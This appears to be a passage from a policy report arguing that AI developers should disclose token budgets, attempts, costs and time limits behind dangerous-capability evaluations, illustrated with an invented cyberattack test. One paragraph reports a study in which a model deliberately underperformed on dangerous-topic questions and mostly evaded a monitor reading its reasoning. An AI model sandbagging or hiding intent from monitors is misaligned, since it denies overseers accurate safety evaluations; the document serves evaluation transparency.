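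California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The Act doesn't specifically require them to report token limits, numbers of attempts or response times, so a developer could publish a score without the information needed to interpret it.

The EU's AI Office can ask developers about budgets when they submit the reports that the European Commission's code requires. Researchers and customers may still have to rely on what developers choose to publish.

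### A complete budget statement

The statement below is an invented example for a test in which a model attacks 40 small computer systems. It contains what readers would need to compare the result with other tests and with a real threat.

| Item | Statement | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Release version, safeguards off, highest reasoning setting | The result shows the model's ability, not what an ordinary user could get from it |
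| Tokens | Up to 50 million per run, counting new input, cached input, reasoning and other output | How the cap compares with those in other tests |
| Attempts and scoring | 5 runs per task; 84 of 200 runs succeeded; 24 of 40 tasks solved at least once | The success rate is 42% for one attempt and 60% for the best of five |
| Feedback | The software confirms whether a flag is correct | The result applies to attackers who can check for success |
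| Scaffold | One agent with a command line and no internet, which summarises its history and doesn't know its budget | What an attacker could improve, and that the same runs show results at lower caps |
| Cost | $54 per run on average, $10,880 in total | Each success cost about $130 |
| Response speed | 80 output tokens a second | How long the model spent writing, and whether faster service might help |
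| Clock | Paused, with no defenders; 8 hours of working time per run | The result says little about a closely watched network |
| How runs ended | 84 succeeded, 70 reached the token cap, 12 ran out of time, 34 gave up | Limits caused 71% of the failures |
| Growth at the cap | 39% success at 25 million tokens, 42% at 50 million | The curve is still rising, so 42% is a lower bound |
| Attacker | A criminal group with a private copy of the target and about $550 to spend on it | Which threat the limits represent |

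The two success rates come from the same runs. A developer who wants a low score could publish only the 42%, and a company selling security software could publish only the 60%. Because the statement gives both, readers can choose the rate that suits the threat, which is 60% for an attacker who can make five attempts without being noticed.

The split between types of token has a large effect on cost. The example uses Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and assumes that cached input costs a tenth as much as new input. The average run uses 22 million cached tokens, 2.6 million new input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens, and costs about $54. Without the caching discount, the same run would cost about $213. If a report gave only the total of 25 million tokens, readers' estimates of the cost could differ by a factor of about four.

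At 80 tokens a second, generating the average run's output takes about 83 minutes. A service 2.5 times as fast would cut that to 33 minutes, which might help some of the 12 runs that ran out of time, but not the 70 that ran out of tokens.

The last doubling of the budget produced six more successes, a gain of 3 percentage points, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. If the developer's capability threshold were 45%, the model's 42% score would be below it, but one more doubling might bring the score up to the threshold, so the developer would have little reason to be confident that the model was safely below it.

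The 34 runs in which the model gave up are harder to interpret. The model may have run out of ideas, or a reminder to continue might have helped, as it did on ExploitBench. It may also have underperformed deliberately. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous topics, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases. A budget statement can show that a model stopped early, but finding out why requires examining the runs.

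### Whether disclosure helps attackers

One objection is that criminals would learn from a detailed statement how much compute they need. If an attack usually succeeds after 70 million tokens, for example, they will know not to stop at 10 million. But someone who already has the model can learn this by leaving it running, and the budget is much less useful to them than the prompts, the scaffold's code or the record of a successful attack.

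Those details need more protection. A record of a biological test could reveal which steps the model solved, and published tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. Developers can still publish the budget while sharing this material only with regulators and independent evaluators, as with sensitive threat scenarios.

Bowen and colleagues recommend a similar division for safety results in general. At a minimum, developers would disclose whether a model exceeds thresholds set in advance. They would also consider publishing raw scores, and would let government institutes test the model before safeguards are added. Anthropic already publishes a redacted version of its risk report.

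However, a developer could use redaction to protect itself, for example by calling an embarrassingly small token budget sensitive. Developers should therefore publish the basic limits for every test they cite in a release decision, and withhold a number only if an outside body agrees that publishing it would be dangerous.

### Keeping the burden small

A full statement for every test would be a lot of work for a small evaluator. But testing software already records token use, running time and the reason each run stopped, which is much of the information needed. Evaluators can usually calculate the success rate at half the cap from the same records.

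A short set of required disclosures would cover most of what readers need. For the invented test, it could read: "We tested the release version at its highest reasoning setting with safeguards off. We made five attempts at each task and averaged the results. Each run could use up to 50 million total tokens and eight working hours, with a paused clock. Limits ended 41% of runs. The success rate was 39% at half the token cap and 42% at the full cap."

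A report on a simple quiz would need even less detail. An evaluator could write that the model had one attempt per question, no tools and a limit of 32,000 tokens, which it never reached. Measuring response speed or describing an attacker would add little.

The amount of detail should also depend on how the developer uses the result. If a model scores far above a threshold and the developer adds the safeguards, a larger budget would rarely change the decision, so reporting the core is enough. A developer that cites a low score to justify leaving out safeguards should publish the full statement, because readers need to know whether the model failed or the test stopped too soon.
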